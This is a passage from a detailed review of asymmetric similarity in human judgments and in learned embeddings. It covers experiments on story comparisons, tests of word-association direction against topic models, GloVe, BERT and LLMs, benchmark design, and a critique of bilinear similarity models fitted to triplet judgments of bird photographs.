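| Weaker story | Coherence gap | Chose the coherent story as referent | Made an inference from the coherent story to the weaker one | Extra informativity with the coherent story as referent |
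|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause removed | 1.99 | 68% | 85% | 2.08 |
| Cause replaced | 2.70 | 79% | 83% | 2.85 |
| Events shuffled | 4.19 | 81% | 73% | 3.70 |

Inferences about the weaker story usually used material from the coherent one. In the pairs with a missing cause, 81% did, while only 24% of inferences about the coherent story used material from the weaker one. Most of the rest were guesses based on the coherent story alone.

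The shuffled stories don't quite fit the pattern, because they had the largest coherence gap but produced the fewest inferences from the coherent story. One explanation is that a shuffled story needs its events put back in order more than it needs new facts. When another group could change either story however they liked, they changed the shuffled one 91% of the time, mostly by rearranging it.

Two further experiments tested other explanations of the preference. If coherence worked like an item bias, a coherent story should make a better referent whatever people compared it with. Bowdle and Gentner had 32 students judge pairs of stories, some from the same set and some from different sets. Students chose the coherent story as referent in 78% of the same-set pairs but only 58% of the different-set pairs. The preference depends largely on the pair, so a bias attached to a single story can't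 fully explain it. However, neither comparison sentence makes much sense when the stories are unrelated, so participants may have been guessing on those pairs.

The contrast model predicts that giving a story more distinctive features should make it a better referent. But adding two irrelevant sentences to a story didn't affect which story students preferred as the referent, and adding two sentences that disrupted the plot made a coherent story a worse referent. In one altered story, a pirate captain finds a duchess among the treasure, loathes her, and then abandons the gold to carry her off because she is so beautiful. With such additions, students chose the coherent story as the referent 54% of the time, compared with 71% for the original pairs. A defender of the contrast model could say that the added sentences weren't salient enough to matter, but Bowdle and Gentner argue that the disruptive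 ones should have been very salient, because people readily notice breaks in a story's logic.

None of these experiments asked participants how similar the stories were. An earlier version, reported in *The Coherence Imbalance Hypothesis* (Gentner and Bowdle, 1994), came closer by having 49 students complete the sentence "Story _ is more similar to Story _ than the reverse". The students put the coherent story second 69% of the time. But the sentence assumes that one direction is more similar, so, as with Tversky's choice between sentences, even participants who thought the two directions were equal had to pick one.

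*Exploring Analogical Asymmetry* (Mo and Gentner, 2024) extended the work to stories with similar plots but different characters and settings. In one, a hunter without feathers for his arrows shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. In the other, a country with poor technology fires missiles at a neighbour that makes powerful computers. The missiles miss, and the attacker later promises peace, but the story contains no mention of the neighbour handing over any technology.

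The 91 participants listed what each pair of stories had in common, then rated which order of comparison was more informative on a 6-point scale. The average rating was 3.85, where 3.5 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the coherent story as referent. The difference from 3.5 was statistically reliable (t(90) = 4.19) but only about a third of a point.

In the lists, one participant wrote that the weaker character gives something to the attacker in both plots, which happens only in the story about the hawk. For at least one of the five pairs, 89% of participants listed such an inference as something the stories shared, even though both stories were on the screen. People can therefore fill in missing facts about one item during a comparison without noticing. If they then rate similarity, they may be rating an altered version of that item.

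### "Similar to" and "different from"

Bowdle and Medin (2001), in *Reference-point Reasoning and Comparison Asymmetries*, looked for a case in which Tversky's explanation and the reference-point explanation make different predictions. On Tversky's account, asymmetries in difference run the opposite way to those in similarity. If people prefer the sentence that makes the stated relation strongest, they should therefore say that North Korea is similar to China, but that China is different from North Korea. If they prefer to put the better landmark second, as the reference-point explanation holds, they should put China second in both cases.

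Forty students saw 32 pairs from eight categories, including zebra and horse, tan and brown, and $105 and $100. Half chose between sentences with "similar to", and half between sentences with "different from". They answered on a 6-point scale, where 3.5 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the sentence with the prominent item as referent. The averages were 4.77 for "similar to" and 4.03 for "different from", both significantly above 3.5. People therefore preferred sentences like "a zebra is different from a horse", as the landmark explanation predicts.

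This result counts against the assumption that people choose the sentence with the strongest relation. That assumption isn't part of the contrast model's formula, so Tversky's defenders could drop it. But then the preference for "North Korea is similar to China" would no longer be evidence that similarity is asymmetric, and the evidence would have to come from ratings and behaviour.

In Bowdle and Medin's second experiment, 80 students rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale. Half answered directional questions and rated every pair in both orders. The other half rated each pair once, answering undirected questions such as "How similar are a zebra and a horse?"

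| Rating | Prominent item as referent | Prominent item as subject | Undirected question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 11.02 | 9.84 | 11.42 |
| Difference | 12.44 | 13.12 | 12.10 |

Both directional differences were significant and in the direction Tversky had reported. They are compatible with either explanation. Bowdle and Medin suggest that people shift their picture of the less prominent item towards the landmark, which makes the items seem more similar and less different. Mo and Gentner's participants made this kind of shift when they filled in missing facts.

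Tversky expected judgments of difference to be more asymmetric than judgments of similarity, because he expected distinctive features to count for more in them. Bowdle and Medin expected judgments of similarity to be more asymmetric, because a statement of difference gives people less reason to apply facts about one item to the other. The asymmetry was larger for similarity (1.18 points against 0.68), but this contrast was only marginally significant across pairs (p < 0.10) and not significant across participants (p < 0.20). In Tversky's data on countries, the asymmetry was larger for difference. The sizes of the asymmetries therefore don't show which explanation is right.

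The ratings help address the demand effects that can arise when people rate both orders. The first experiment showed that "a horse is different from a zebra" sounds less natural than the reverse, yet participants gave that order the higher difference rating. So they weren't just giving lower ratings to odd-sounding questions. They may still have taken an awkward comparison as a sign that the two things didn't go together, which would lower similarity ratings and raise difference ratings.

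Undirected similarity ratings were close to directional ratings with the prominent item as referent and significantly higher than those with it as subject. Bowdle and Medin infer that people mentally convert an undirected question into the natural directional one. This is plausible, but the undirected ratings came from different people, who saw each pair only once. Participants who rated both orders may have exaggerated the difference by giving the less natural order lower ratings, which would produce the same pattern.

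The size of the effect also depends on the experiment's design. The 1.18-point asymmetry in similarity is about 6% of the scale, twice what Aguilar and Medin found when their participants rated both orders. When each participant sees only one order, the average asymmetry is close to zero. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically shift one item towards the other, since they should do so whether or not they see both orders. It is consistent with the simpler figure-ground account, which predicts a strong preference between sentences but doesn't require a difference in similarity.

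### Whether the direction belongs to the question

If wording creates the asymmetry, a symmetric representation may be accurate. The distance between two embeddings could correctly describe how similar North Korea and China are, just as a single physical distance describes how far apart a garage and a bicycle are. The asymmetry would arise only when someone asked how similar one country is to the other.

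To answer such a question as people do, a system would still need information that the distance doesn't contain. On the figure-ground account, it would need a measure of how good a landmark each item makes, which could be one number per item. On Bowdle and Gentner's account, it would also need a record of which facts depend on which others. The distance between two monks' stories doesn't record that Peter fasted because he thought he had sinned, so it can't show which story that explanation should be carried over to.

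Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, question whether people store similarities. They argue that the comparison helps determine which properties count. In one study they cite, participants judged a raccoon and a snake much less similar without context than when thinking about pets. Tversky, too, wrote that people extract a limited set of relevant features for each task. The two sides therefore agree that similarity depends on how people approach a comparison, but they disagree about whether the direction of a comparison changes the weights of fixed features or what people believe about one of the items.

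### Tasks without sentences

The best evidence against the wording explanation comes from tasks in which participants don't read or judge a sentence. Grammar can't explain the asymmetric letter confusions or the distances on Rosch's board.

These results are less of a problem if the landmark is a more general idea than a grammatical role. In Talmy's account, the figure moves or could move relative to a ground that stays put. Rosch's board had this arrangement, with one item fixed and the other in the participant's hand. The letter experiment also kept the same standard throughout a block of trials. Both tasks could have given the comparison a direction without words, so their results are stronger evidence against a purely grammatical explanation than against the idea that asymmetry belongs to the act of comparing.

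Even when participants have no wording to interpret, the way an experiment presents two items can change how similar they appear, so indirect tasks don't directly measure a stored similarity either. Medin and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Stephen Palmer in which participants decided whether two figures were the same. Shared structure affected their answers more when the figures appeared together than when one appeared a second before the other.

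## Tests of learned embeddings against human judgments

Most tests of whether embeddings capture asymmetry use word associations instead of similarity ratings. Large collections of associations use the same words as prompts and responses, so researchers can compare how often "keg" makes people think of "beer" with how often "beer" makes them think of "keg". Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't reproduce this difference, but a conditional probability calculated from the same vectors can.

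### Word associations and word frequency

For a widely used dataset, Douglas Nelson and colleagues gave more than 6,000 people cue words and asked for the first word that came to mind, collecting about 750,000 responses to 5,019 cues, or roughly 150 per cue. *Topics in Semantic Representation* (Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, 2007) used these responses to compare two ways of learning word meanings from text. Both start by counting how often each of 26,243 words occurs in each of 37,651 passages from school reading materials.

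Latent semantic analysis compresses these counts into a vector for each word and compares the vectors by cosine. A topic model instead treats each passage as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of word probabilities. A finance topic, for example, gives high probabilities to "federal" and "reserve". The strength of the association from word w₁ to word w₂ is the probability of w₂ given w₁, which adds up the contributions of all topics z:

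P(w₂|w₁) = Σ P(w₂|z) P(z|w₁).

The cue word makes some topics more likely, and those topics make the second word more or less likely. In the fitted model, the probability of "doctor" was 0.0003 without a cue, 0.007 after "nurse" and 0.00008 after "hockey".

The topic model predicted people's responses better than cosines did. When Griffiths and colleagues ranked all the possible responses to each cue, the most common human response had a median rank of 18 with the topic model and 31 with cosines.

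They then tested direction, using 45,063 pairs in which people had given at least one word in response to the other. In 86% of the pairs, the association was at least ten times as strong in one direction as in the other. For instance, people often answered "cobra" with "snake" but rarely answered "snake" with "cobra".

The 86% figure can exaggerate the asymmetry. If 3 of 150 people respond to one word with another and nobody does the reverse, the ratio is infinite, but the difference is only 2 percentage points. Most of the asymmetric pairs are probably like this, since *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths, 2017) reports only 7,096 pairs in Nelson's data with responses in both directions. Competition between possible responses can also make associations asymmetric even when similarity is symmetric, as with leopard and tiger.

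Cosines predict no asymmetry. The topic model predicted the stronger direction for 79.8% of the asymmetric pairs, but guessing that the stronger direction runs from the rarer word to the more common one was right for 79.4%, and the difference was not significant.

The near-tie follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of w₂ given w₁ is the joint probability of the two words divided by the probability of w₁. The joint probability is the same in both orders, so it cancels when we compare the two directions:

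P(w₂|w₁) / P(w₁|w₂) = P(w₂) / P(w₁).

If the model assigns "beer" 20 times the probability of "keg", it must predict that "keg" leads to "beer" 20 times as often as the reverse, whatever topics the words share. The topics help predict which words go together, but the direction of the asymmetry depends only on an item bias, a single number for each word that reflects how common it is.

Latent semantic analysis could therefore predict direction about as well if researchers combined its cosines with word frequencies. Griffiths and colleagues attribute the problem to the cosine rather than to the information in the vectors. Word frequency predicts the wrong direction for the fifth of asymmetric pairs in which the rarer word is the more likely response, so those pairs are more informative.

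### A directional probability from symmetric vectors

Nematzadeh and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer kinds of word embedding, word2vec and GloVe, which learns its vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. Besides cosines, they calculated a conditional probability from the dot products:

p(w₂|w₁) = exp(w₂·w₁) / Σ exp(wⱼ·w₁).

The numerator is the same in both orders because the dot product is symmetric. The denominator sums the same expression over every word in the vocabulary, each paired with the cue, so it changes when the cue changes.

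Suppose the numerator for "keg" and "beer" is 30. If the sum over the vocabulary is 100 for "keg" and 1,500 for "beer", the probability of "beer" given "keg" is 30/100, or 0.3, and the probability of "keg" given "beer" is 30/1,500, or 0.02. A word has a large sum if its vector is long or if many other words lie in a similar direction. The ratio between the two probabilities is always the ratio between the two sums, so the sum acts as an item bias, like the one in the similarity choice model.

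For the 7,096 pairs with responses in both directions, Nematzadeh and colleagues divided the human probability in one direction by the probability in the other. They did the same for each model and correlated the model's ratios with the human ratios. The table gives the correlations for the models, which include two versions of word2vec. CBOW learns to predict a word from its neighbours, and skip-gram learns to predict the neighbours from the word.

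| Training text | Word2vec, CBOW | Word2vec, skip-gram | GloVe | Topic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School texts, 8 million words | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia, 3.9 billion words | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.43 | Not tested |
| Largest available model | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.48 | Not tested |

In tests by Nematzadeh and colleagues, GloVe's conditional probabilities predicted asymmetric similarity almost as well as the topic model did, though GloVe needed far more text to do so (about 6 billion words for the largest version). Their conclusion that word2vec and GloVe can't predict asymmetric similarity is true of the two models' cosines, but too strong for GloVe's conditional probabilities. Their table has no column for word frequency, so it doesn't show whether any of the models predicts the size of the asymmetries better than frequency alone.

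Conditional probability did not solve the problem with the triangle inequality. People associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but not "asteroid" with "buckle". In the newer embeddings, when the first two associations in such a chain were very strong, the third was never close to zero, even when measured by conditional probability.

### Comparisons between word pairs

People can also judge whether two pairs of words have similar relationships, as in "kitten is to cat as chick is to chicken". In an embedding, the difference between two words' vectors represents their relationship. The cosine between two such difference vectors measures how similar the relationships are, and it is the same whichever pair comes first.

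In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths tested whether people give the same similarity rating to two relationships in either order, as a symmetric distance implies. For each comparison, participants saw one word pair, thought about how its words were related, and then rated how similar that relationship was to the one in a second pair on a 7-point scale. There were about 1,000 participants. Each saw a given comparison in only one order, and each order received about 50 ratings. Of 500 comparisons, 77 had significantly different ratings in the two orders, whereas chance alone would produce about 25.

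The average rating was 4.76 when "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run", and 2.36 in the reverse order. The researchers suggest that people who start with "angry : smile" notice that an angry person doesn't want to smile, and then that an exhausted person doesn't want to run. People who start with "exhausted : run" may instead think that running makes a person exhausted, which has no parallel in "angry : smile". The rating was also higher when "hairdresser : comb" came before "pitcher : baseball" (6.10) than in the reverse order (4.84).

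About a third of the 77 differences are probably due to chance, which leaves a real effect in roughly one comparison in ten. The examples are also among the more striking differences, so a replication would probably find smaller ones for the same comparisons.

This result doesn't conflict with the failed replication of Tversky's country ratings, because the replication tested for an average shift in one direction. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in that average.

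They write that better embedding methods cannot overcome these violations. But a different comparison function might, and they suggest exploring measures that don't have to obey the metric axioms. If their explanation is right, such a function would probably need more than an item bias, because the shift depends on which relationship the first pair brings to mind and whether the second pair shares it.

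### Embeddings that change with the sentence

Word2vec and GloVe give a word the same vector wherever it appears. A language model such as BERT computes a new vector for each occurrence, based on the surrounding words. "China" therefore has one vector in "North Korea is similar to China" and another in "China is similar to North Korea". Cosine is symmetric, but the cosine between the two countries' vectors can still differ between the sentences because the vectors are different.

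*Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings* (Rodriguez and Merlo, 2020) tests embeddings on an updated version of Tversky and Gati's 21 pairs of countries. With the wording "is similar to", the cosine was higher for 16 pairs when the more prominent country came second, as Tversky would predict. If each direction were equally likely, 16 or more pairs would fit the prediction about 1% of the time. The count fell to 14 pairs with "is roughly" and 12 with "is essentially", which chance could easily produce.

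The pattern did not extend to other words. Rodriguez and Merlo tested 652 pairs of nouns or verbs in which one word is more general, such as "animal" and "dog". They expected "a dog is similar to an animal" to produce the higher cosine, but on average the reverse order did (0.452 against 0.443). They based this expectation on their own intuition rather than ratings, so the result is only weak evidence of a mismatch with human judgments.

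Their comparison with word associations is more informative because it uses human data. The response was a more common word than the cue in 63% of the human associations they analysed, but in only 30% of cases when they used BERT's nearest neighbours as the responses. They took these neighbours from BERT's fixed vocabulary vectors, without a sentence as context, so the vectors BERT produces for words in sentences could still match the human pattern more closely.

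In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models encode the direction of relations between words, without relying on cosine. They studied relations such as hypernymy, the relation between a specific word and a more general one, as with "robin" and "bird". For each relation, they trained a bilinear similarity, x^T W y, on the models' vectors for pairs of nouns, then predicted the relation with the highest score. To test direction, they swapped the two nouns and counted a pair as correct only if the prediction was right in the original order and changed to the reverse relation after the swap.

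Cao and colleagues subtracted the score of an identical test trained on random vectors, to remove the part of the score that required no information about the words. The best result was for hypernymy in LLaMA-3.1-8B, at 18 percentage points above random vectors. For part-whole relations, such as "leg" and "body", the same model reached only 7 points above. They conclude that these models generally capture direction poorly.

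The scoring makes it hard to tell how much of this is due to direction. A pair fails if the test doesn't recognise the relation, and recognition was poor. LLaMA scored only 0.25 above random vectors for hypernymy on a separate measure of how well the test identified each relation. The test was also demanding, since none of the nouns used for testing had appeared in training. LLaMA and the other models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and the main results use only each model's final layer.

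Even a perfect score would not show whether the vectors match human similarity judgments, because the correct answers were facts about categories taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The fact that a robin is a kind of bird, and not the reverse, doesn't determine whether people rate a robin as more similar to a bird than a bird is to a robin.

### What language models answer

Researchers can also ask a language model for a similarity rating instead of comparing its internal vectors, and the two methods can give different results. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on judging which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. It compared the majority choice of human raters with the choice implied by the cosines between a model's vectors. For models trained to follow instructions, it also compared the human choice with the model's written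 answer.

The vectors of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters matched the human majority on 80% of the questions, but its answers matched on only 48%, about the level of guessing. For the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, the vectors matched on 82% and the answers on 83%. The percentages for vectors are somewhat inflated because Linhardt and colleagues reported each model's best layer. Still, the gap in the small models is large enough to show that human-like vectors don't guarantee human-like answers. We also can't infer from a model's answers that its vectors are human-like, since it could give asymmetric ratings even though the cosines between its vectors are symmetric.

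In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-4, to rate Tversky and Gati's pairs of countries from 0 to 20. They used three wordings and four temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is), which made 96 combinations. They counted a combination as human-like if it met two conditions:

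- When each prompt contained one order, ratings were significantly higher with the less prominent country first.
- When a single prompt contained both orders, the ratings did not differ significantly.

They report that nine combinations met both conditions, but their table lists only eight. At a 5% significance threshold, about five of the 96 combinations would meet the first condition by chance, so eight or nine is weak evidence of any real asymmetry. Three of the eight used the question "how similar are a and b?", which isn't directional, and Tversky expected no asymmetry for it.

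The second condition also assumes the opposite of what human studies have found. Uprety and colleagues assumed that people who see both orders together will give them the same rating. Aguilar and Medin found an asymmetry only when participants rated both orders in succession, and the largest replication found none when each participant saw only one order. A model that gave the same ratings in both orders across separate prompts would match that replication better than the models Uprety and colleagues describe as aligned with people.

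Word associations avoid this problem because the human asymmetry is large. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) provides associations generated by language models. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses these associations alongside human responses, with 10,527 cues for each of three models. Where a response is also a cue, researchers could calculate the ratio between the two directions of association for both models and people. They would need to compare the result with word frequency, because a model that only favoured common words would correctly predict the stronger direction for most pairs.

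### How benchmarks remove asymmetry

A benchmark can't reward a model for matching human asymmetries if its data contain none. The usual way to measure representational alignment can remove them at three points:

1. **Collecting the judgments.** The researcher asks "how similar are a and b?", or shows the items in random order and averages the ratings.
2. **Building the table.** The researcher enters one number for each pair in a table with a row and a column for every item. The number for a and b appears twice, once on each side of the diagonal.
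3. **Comparing the tables.** The two halves are identical, so the researcher correlates only one half of the human table with the same half of the model's table.

For North Korea and China, the first step averages Tversky and Gati's two mean ratings, 14.2 and 13.1, into a single rating of about 13.7. A model that predicts the two original ratings therefore scores no higher than one that predicts 13.7 for both orders.

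*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* describes a benchmark of more than 5,000 comparisons between word pairs, which Chen and colleagues built before testing the effect of order. They showed the two word pairs in each comparison side by side, chose at random which went on the left, and averaged the ratings. If left-right order affects ratings the way order did in their later experiment, the averaged ratings can't show it.

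In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 participants rate individual sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic, instead of comparing pairs of sentences. The researchers then calculated Euclidean distances between the sentences' ratings. For 240 sentences, this gives a table of 57,600 distances, of which they kept the 28,680 above the diagonal. Dropping the rest lost no information about direction, because Euclidean distances are symmetric.

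In other benchmarks, people make choices instead of giving ratings. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed 115 participants two pairs of words or images at a time and asked which pair was more similar. They then checked whether 12 embedding models, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI, gave the chosen pair the higher cosine. The two items in a pair have the same role in both the human choice and the cosine. Odd-one-out tasks, in which people see three items and pick the one that least belongs, also give the items in a pair the same role. The choice implies that the other two items form the most similar pair, but not which of those two is more similar to the other.

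Triplet judgments, in which one item is the query and the other two are options, could test for asymmetry if the query were swapped with an option to see whether the implied similarity changes. *Cat, Rat, Meow* doesn't make this swap, but it does compare people's choices with models' vectors. With "cat" as the query, for example, most people chose "meow" over "rat", while "cat" was closer to "rat" in the vectors of every model without instruction training.

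Swapping would not reveal an item bias anyway. Suppose the similarity of query q to option a is s(q,a) + r(q) + c(a), where s is symmetric and r and c are item biases. The term r(q) is the same for both options, so it can't affect the choice. Replacing it with c(q), which is also the same for both options, gives s(q,a) + c(q) + c(a), which is symmetric and leads to the same choices. The topic model and the conditional probabilities from word2vec and GloVe have this form once we take logarithms. No set of triplet judgments, however large, could distinguish such a model from a symmetric one.

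Triplets can reveal asymmetries that depend on the particular pair, but only if each item serves as the query. Suppose that people choose "rat" over "meow" for "cat", "cat" over "rat" for "meow", and "meow" over "cat" for "rat". Under a symmetric score, the first choice would mean that cat–rat is more similar than cat–meow, the second that cat–meow is more similar than rat–meow, and the third that rat–meow is more similar than cat–rat. No symmetric score can satisfy all three. Researchers who fit directional scores to triplets, as some have done with images of birds, need to check that their data contain such cycles more often than expected by chance.

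Researchers can test for asymmetry in similarity ratings by collecting ratings of each pair in both orders and analysing the differences separately, as Nematzadeh and colleagues did with associations. They would first correlate the human and model averages for each pair, as they do now, and then correlate the human differences between orders with the model's. The second correlation is meaningful only if the human differences are repeatable, which researchers can check by splitting the participants into two groups and comparing their results.

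## Asymmetric linear transforms fitted to human choices

Researchers who want a model's similarities to match people's can leave the embeddings unchanged and replace cosine with a score that uses a matrix of weights learned from people's choices. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) did this with photographs of birds in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*. Their predictions improved when they let the score depend on the order of the two images, and they concluded that human similarity judgments are asymmetric. The improvement is weaker evidence about people than it seems, because the models they compared differed in more than whether the score was symmetric and because triplet judgments don't reveal some kinds of asymmetry.

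### How a matrix makes a score directional

They fitted a bilinear similarity score, s(x,y) = x^T W y, where W is a square table of weights with one row and one column for each entry of the embeddings. The weight in row i and column j multiplies entry i of x by entry j of y, and the score is the sum of these products. If W has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is the ordinary dot product. Weights off the diagonal compare different entries, such as the first bird's beak length with the second bird's redness. If that weight differs from the one for the first bird's redness and the second bird's beak length, the score is directional, meaning that swapping the birds can change it.

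Any W is the sum of a symmetric part, S = (W + W^T)/2, and a skew part, K = (W − W^T)/2, where W^T is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Since y^T W x is the same number as x^T W^T y, the difference between the two directions is

s(x,y) − s(y,x) = x^T (W − W^T) y = 2x^T K y.

S therefore sets the average of the two scores, and K sets the difference between them.

The earlier made-up embeddings were n = (1, 2) for North Korea and c = (4, 3) for China. If W has the rows (1, 0.1) and (0.3, 1), the similarity of North Korea to China is 1×1×4 + 0.1×1×3 + 0.3×2×4 + 1×2×3 = 12.7, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 1×4×1 + 0.1×4×2 + 0.3×3×1 + 1×3×2 = 11.7. The skew part K has the rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0), so 2n^T K c = 2(−0.1×1×3 + 0.1×2×4) = 1, which equals the difference between the two similarities.

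In two dimensions, the sign of the difference depends only on whether the second vector is clockwise or anticlockwise from the first. With this K, the score is higher than in the reverse order when the second vector is clockwise, as China is from North Korea. If three vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, each is clockwise from the one before, so they form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. Item biases cannot produce such a cycle, so a bilinear similarity can represent asymmetries specific to particular pairs. It can also imitate item biases if some entry of the embedding has the same value for every item, because the terms containing that constant then depend on at most one of the two items.

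### Fitting choices about birds

Attarian and colleagues built on a simpler method from Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths. *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016) gave each entry of a network's embedding its own weight and fitted the weights to human similarity judgments. This is a bilinear similarity with a diagonal W. Their follow-up, *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017), covers six sets of natural images, including animals, fruits and furniture. A diagonal matrix is always symmetric. Their table of human judgments was symmetric too, so they predicted only the half above the diagonal.

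Attarian and colleagues questioned reweighting entries individually. A network's last layer could undo any rotation of its embeddings, so individual entries needn't correspond to anything that people notice. A full matrix can combine entries before comparing them, but its drawback is that it needs about 16.8 million weights for embeddings with 4,096 entries.

The data came from an existing set of judgments about four families of birds (orioles, warblers, sparrows and cardinals). Each family had four species and each species had 13 photographs, making 208 images. Some participants saw a query image with two reference images and chose the reference more similar to the query. Others saw eight references and chose the two most similar. Each eight-reference trial gives 12 triplet constraints, because each of the two chosen images is judged more similar to the query than each of the six others.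 The full set has 112,784 constraints.

The embeddings came from VGG16, a network trained to classify photographs. The researchers projected them onto the top k principal components, the k directions along which a separate set of 23,400 bird photographs varied most, and then fitted W under four restrictions.

| Restriction | How they built W | What the score does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ones on the diagonal | Takes the dot product of the embeddings as they are |
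| Diagonal | Non-negative weights on the diagonal | Stretches or shrinks each component first |
| Symmetric | W = V^T V, with V free | Transforms both embeddings by V, then takes their dot product |
| Unconstrained | Every weight free | Can give different scores in the two directions |

To predict a choice, the model takes the difference between the two references' scores with the query and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Attarian and colleagues trained each model on about 90,000 triplets and tested it on the remaining 22,500, repeating this five times with different splits. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the participant's choice a probability above 50%.

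The original embeddings predicted 67.8% of choices, the older diagonal method predicted 78.0%, and the best model predicted 90.3%. Removing each restriction improved the predictions, so the unconstrained model beat the symmetric one, which beat the diagonal one.

Only part of the rise from 67.8% to 90.3% is therefore due to direction. Attarian and colleagues plot the gain from dropping symmetry as a gap between two curves but do not give a number. The gain must be less than the 12.3 points between the older diagonal method and the best model, because some of that difference comes from replacing the diagonal matrix with a full symmetric one.

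They expected the largest models to overfit badly, since the unconstrained matrix had about 185 weights for every training triplet, and were surprised when accuracy on held-out triplets kept rising. The small number of images explains much of this. However many weights W has, it affects the predictions only through the scores between 208 images, which form 43,056 ordered pairs, less than half the number of training triplets. When the test triplets use the same images, the model is in effect completing a table whose rows and columns all appeared in training.

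Accuracy fell when Attarian and colleagues tested the models on choices about new images, holding out images instead of triplets and using 2,048 components. The models kept the same ranking, so the unconstrained model's advantage probably didn't come purely from memorising pairs. The test was fairly easy, though. They held out just enough images to keep the training set about the same size, which would take only about 15 of the 208 if all images appeared equally often. More than 90% of the test triplets would then contain one new image and two familiar ones, and the new image would usually show a familiar species.

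### What else changed along with symmetry

A matrix V^T V is symmetric and positive semidefinite, so no vector can have a negative similarity with itself. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this. If W has 1 and −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the vector (0, 1) has a similarity of −1 with itself, and sharing the second component makes two images less similar. *Generalization Bounds for Metric and Similarity Learning* (2012) analyses models whose matrices are symmetric but not necessarily positive semidefinite. Attarian and colleagues reported such a model only with a diagonal matrix, in their version of the older method. Moving from their full symmetric model to the unconstrained one removed both the symmetry and the positive semidefiniteness restrictions, so the gain could come from removing either.

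In principle, the "symmetric" model could fit any set of choices that a symmetric score can fit, even though its scores had to be positive semidefinite. Adding a large enough number to every image's similarity with itself makes any symmetric table of scores positive semidefinite, and this doesn't change the predicted choices because no triplet compares an image with itself. With 2,048 components for 208 images, the model also had enough freedom to produce such a table. But training may not find it, and two models that fit the training choices equally well can still make different predictions for new ones. *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Similarity Learning* (2018) describes the positive semidefinite restriction as useful regularization, so removing it can change a model's accuracy even if people's judgments are perfectly symmetric.

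Chechik, Sharma and colleagues had already run versions of the missing controls in *Large Scale Online Learning of Image Similarity Through Ranking* (2010). Their method, OASIS, learns an unconstrained W from triplets based on category labels instead of human comparisons. Each training step takes an image, a second image from the same category and a third from a different one. The method adjusts W unless the first image's score with the second exceeds its score with the third by at least 1. These data have no direction, because two images that share a category share it in either order.

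Chechik and colleagues compared OASIS with three symmetric variants, which did slightly worse or equally well. One variant replaced the trained W with its symmetric part, which did not change precision because W was already almost symmetric (0.94 on an index where 1 is perfect symmetry). So an unconstrained model can do slightly better than some symmetric ones even when the data contain no asymmetry to learn. They cited Tversky and noted that their model could easily capture asymmetric human judgments, but they did not test whether it would.

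Their results for positive semidefiniteness are closer to the problem with the bird models. On 20 categories, precision was highest when they trained W freely and made it positive semidefinite only at the end. Imposing the restriction repeatedly during training gave lower precision, probably because early estimates of which directions to remove were noisy. In the conference version, *An Online Algorithm for Large Scale Image Similarity Learning*, Chechik, Sharma and colleagues likewise report that similarities learned freely and then converted into metrics were more precise than similarities learned as metrics from the start. The final scores in these cases were symmetric, so asymmetry cannot explain the advantage. Attarian and colleagues built their symmetric W from V^T V throughout training, which may have put it at a similar disadvantage.

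In the bird study, however, requiring a diagonal matrix to have non-negative weights, which makes it positive semidefinite, slightly improved accuracy over the older method that allowed negative weights. The older method also penalised large weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction either, but it suggests that the restriction isn't always harmful.

Attarian and colleagues also used very different learning rates, 10⁻⁹ for the unconstrained model and 10⁻⁵ for all the others. Using different rates is sensible because a small change to V affects V^T V differently from the way a small change to W affects W. But they do not describe tuning each rate to get the best performance from its model. They stopped training when accuracy on the training triplets no longer improved from one block of ten passes through the data to the next, so a model with an unsuitable learning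 rate could have stopped well before it reached its best fit.

The data split may also have favoured the unconstrained model. They describe holding out individual triplets, not whole trials. Suppose a participant saw query Q with eight references and chose A and B over C, D and four others. If the training set includes "A over C", "A over D" and "B over C", then "B over D" is easy to guess, even if the participant's choices were idiosyncratic. The unconstrained model can store these choices in scores that apply only when Q is the query. A symmetric model has to use the same score for Q and A when A is the query and Q is a reference, and the participants in those trials may have chosen differently.

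If most constraints came from displays with eight references, each ordered pair of images appeared in fewer than two trials on average. Many differences between a pair's two directions would then reflect differences between the one or two participants who judged each direction, and an unconstrained model would gain accuracy by learning them. Holding out images only partly solves this problem. If image C is held out, the model can still learn that the participant chose A over D in the same trial, which makes "A over C" easier to predict.

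### What triplets can identify

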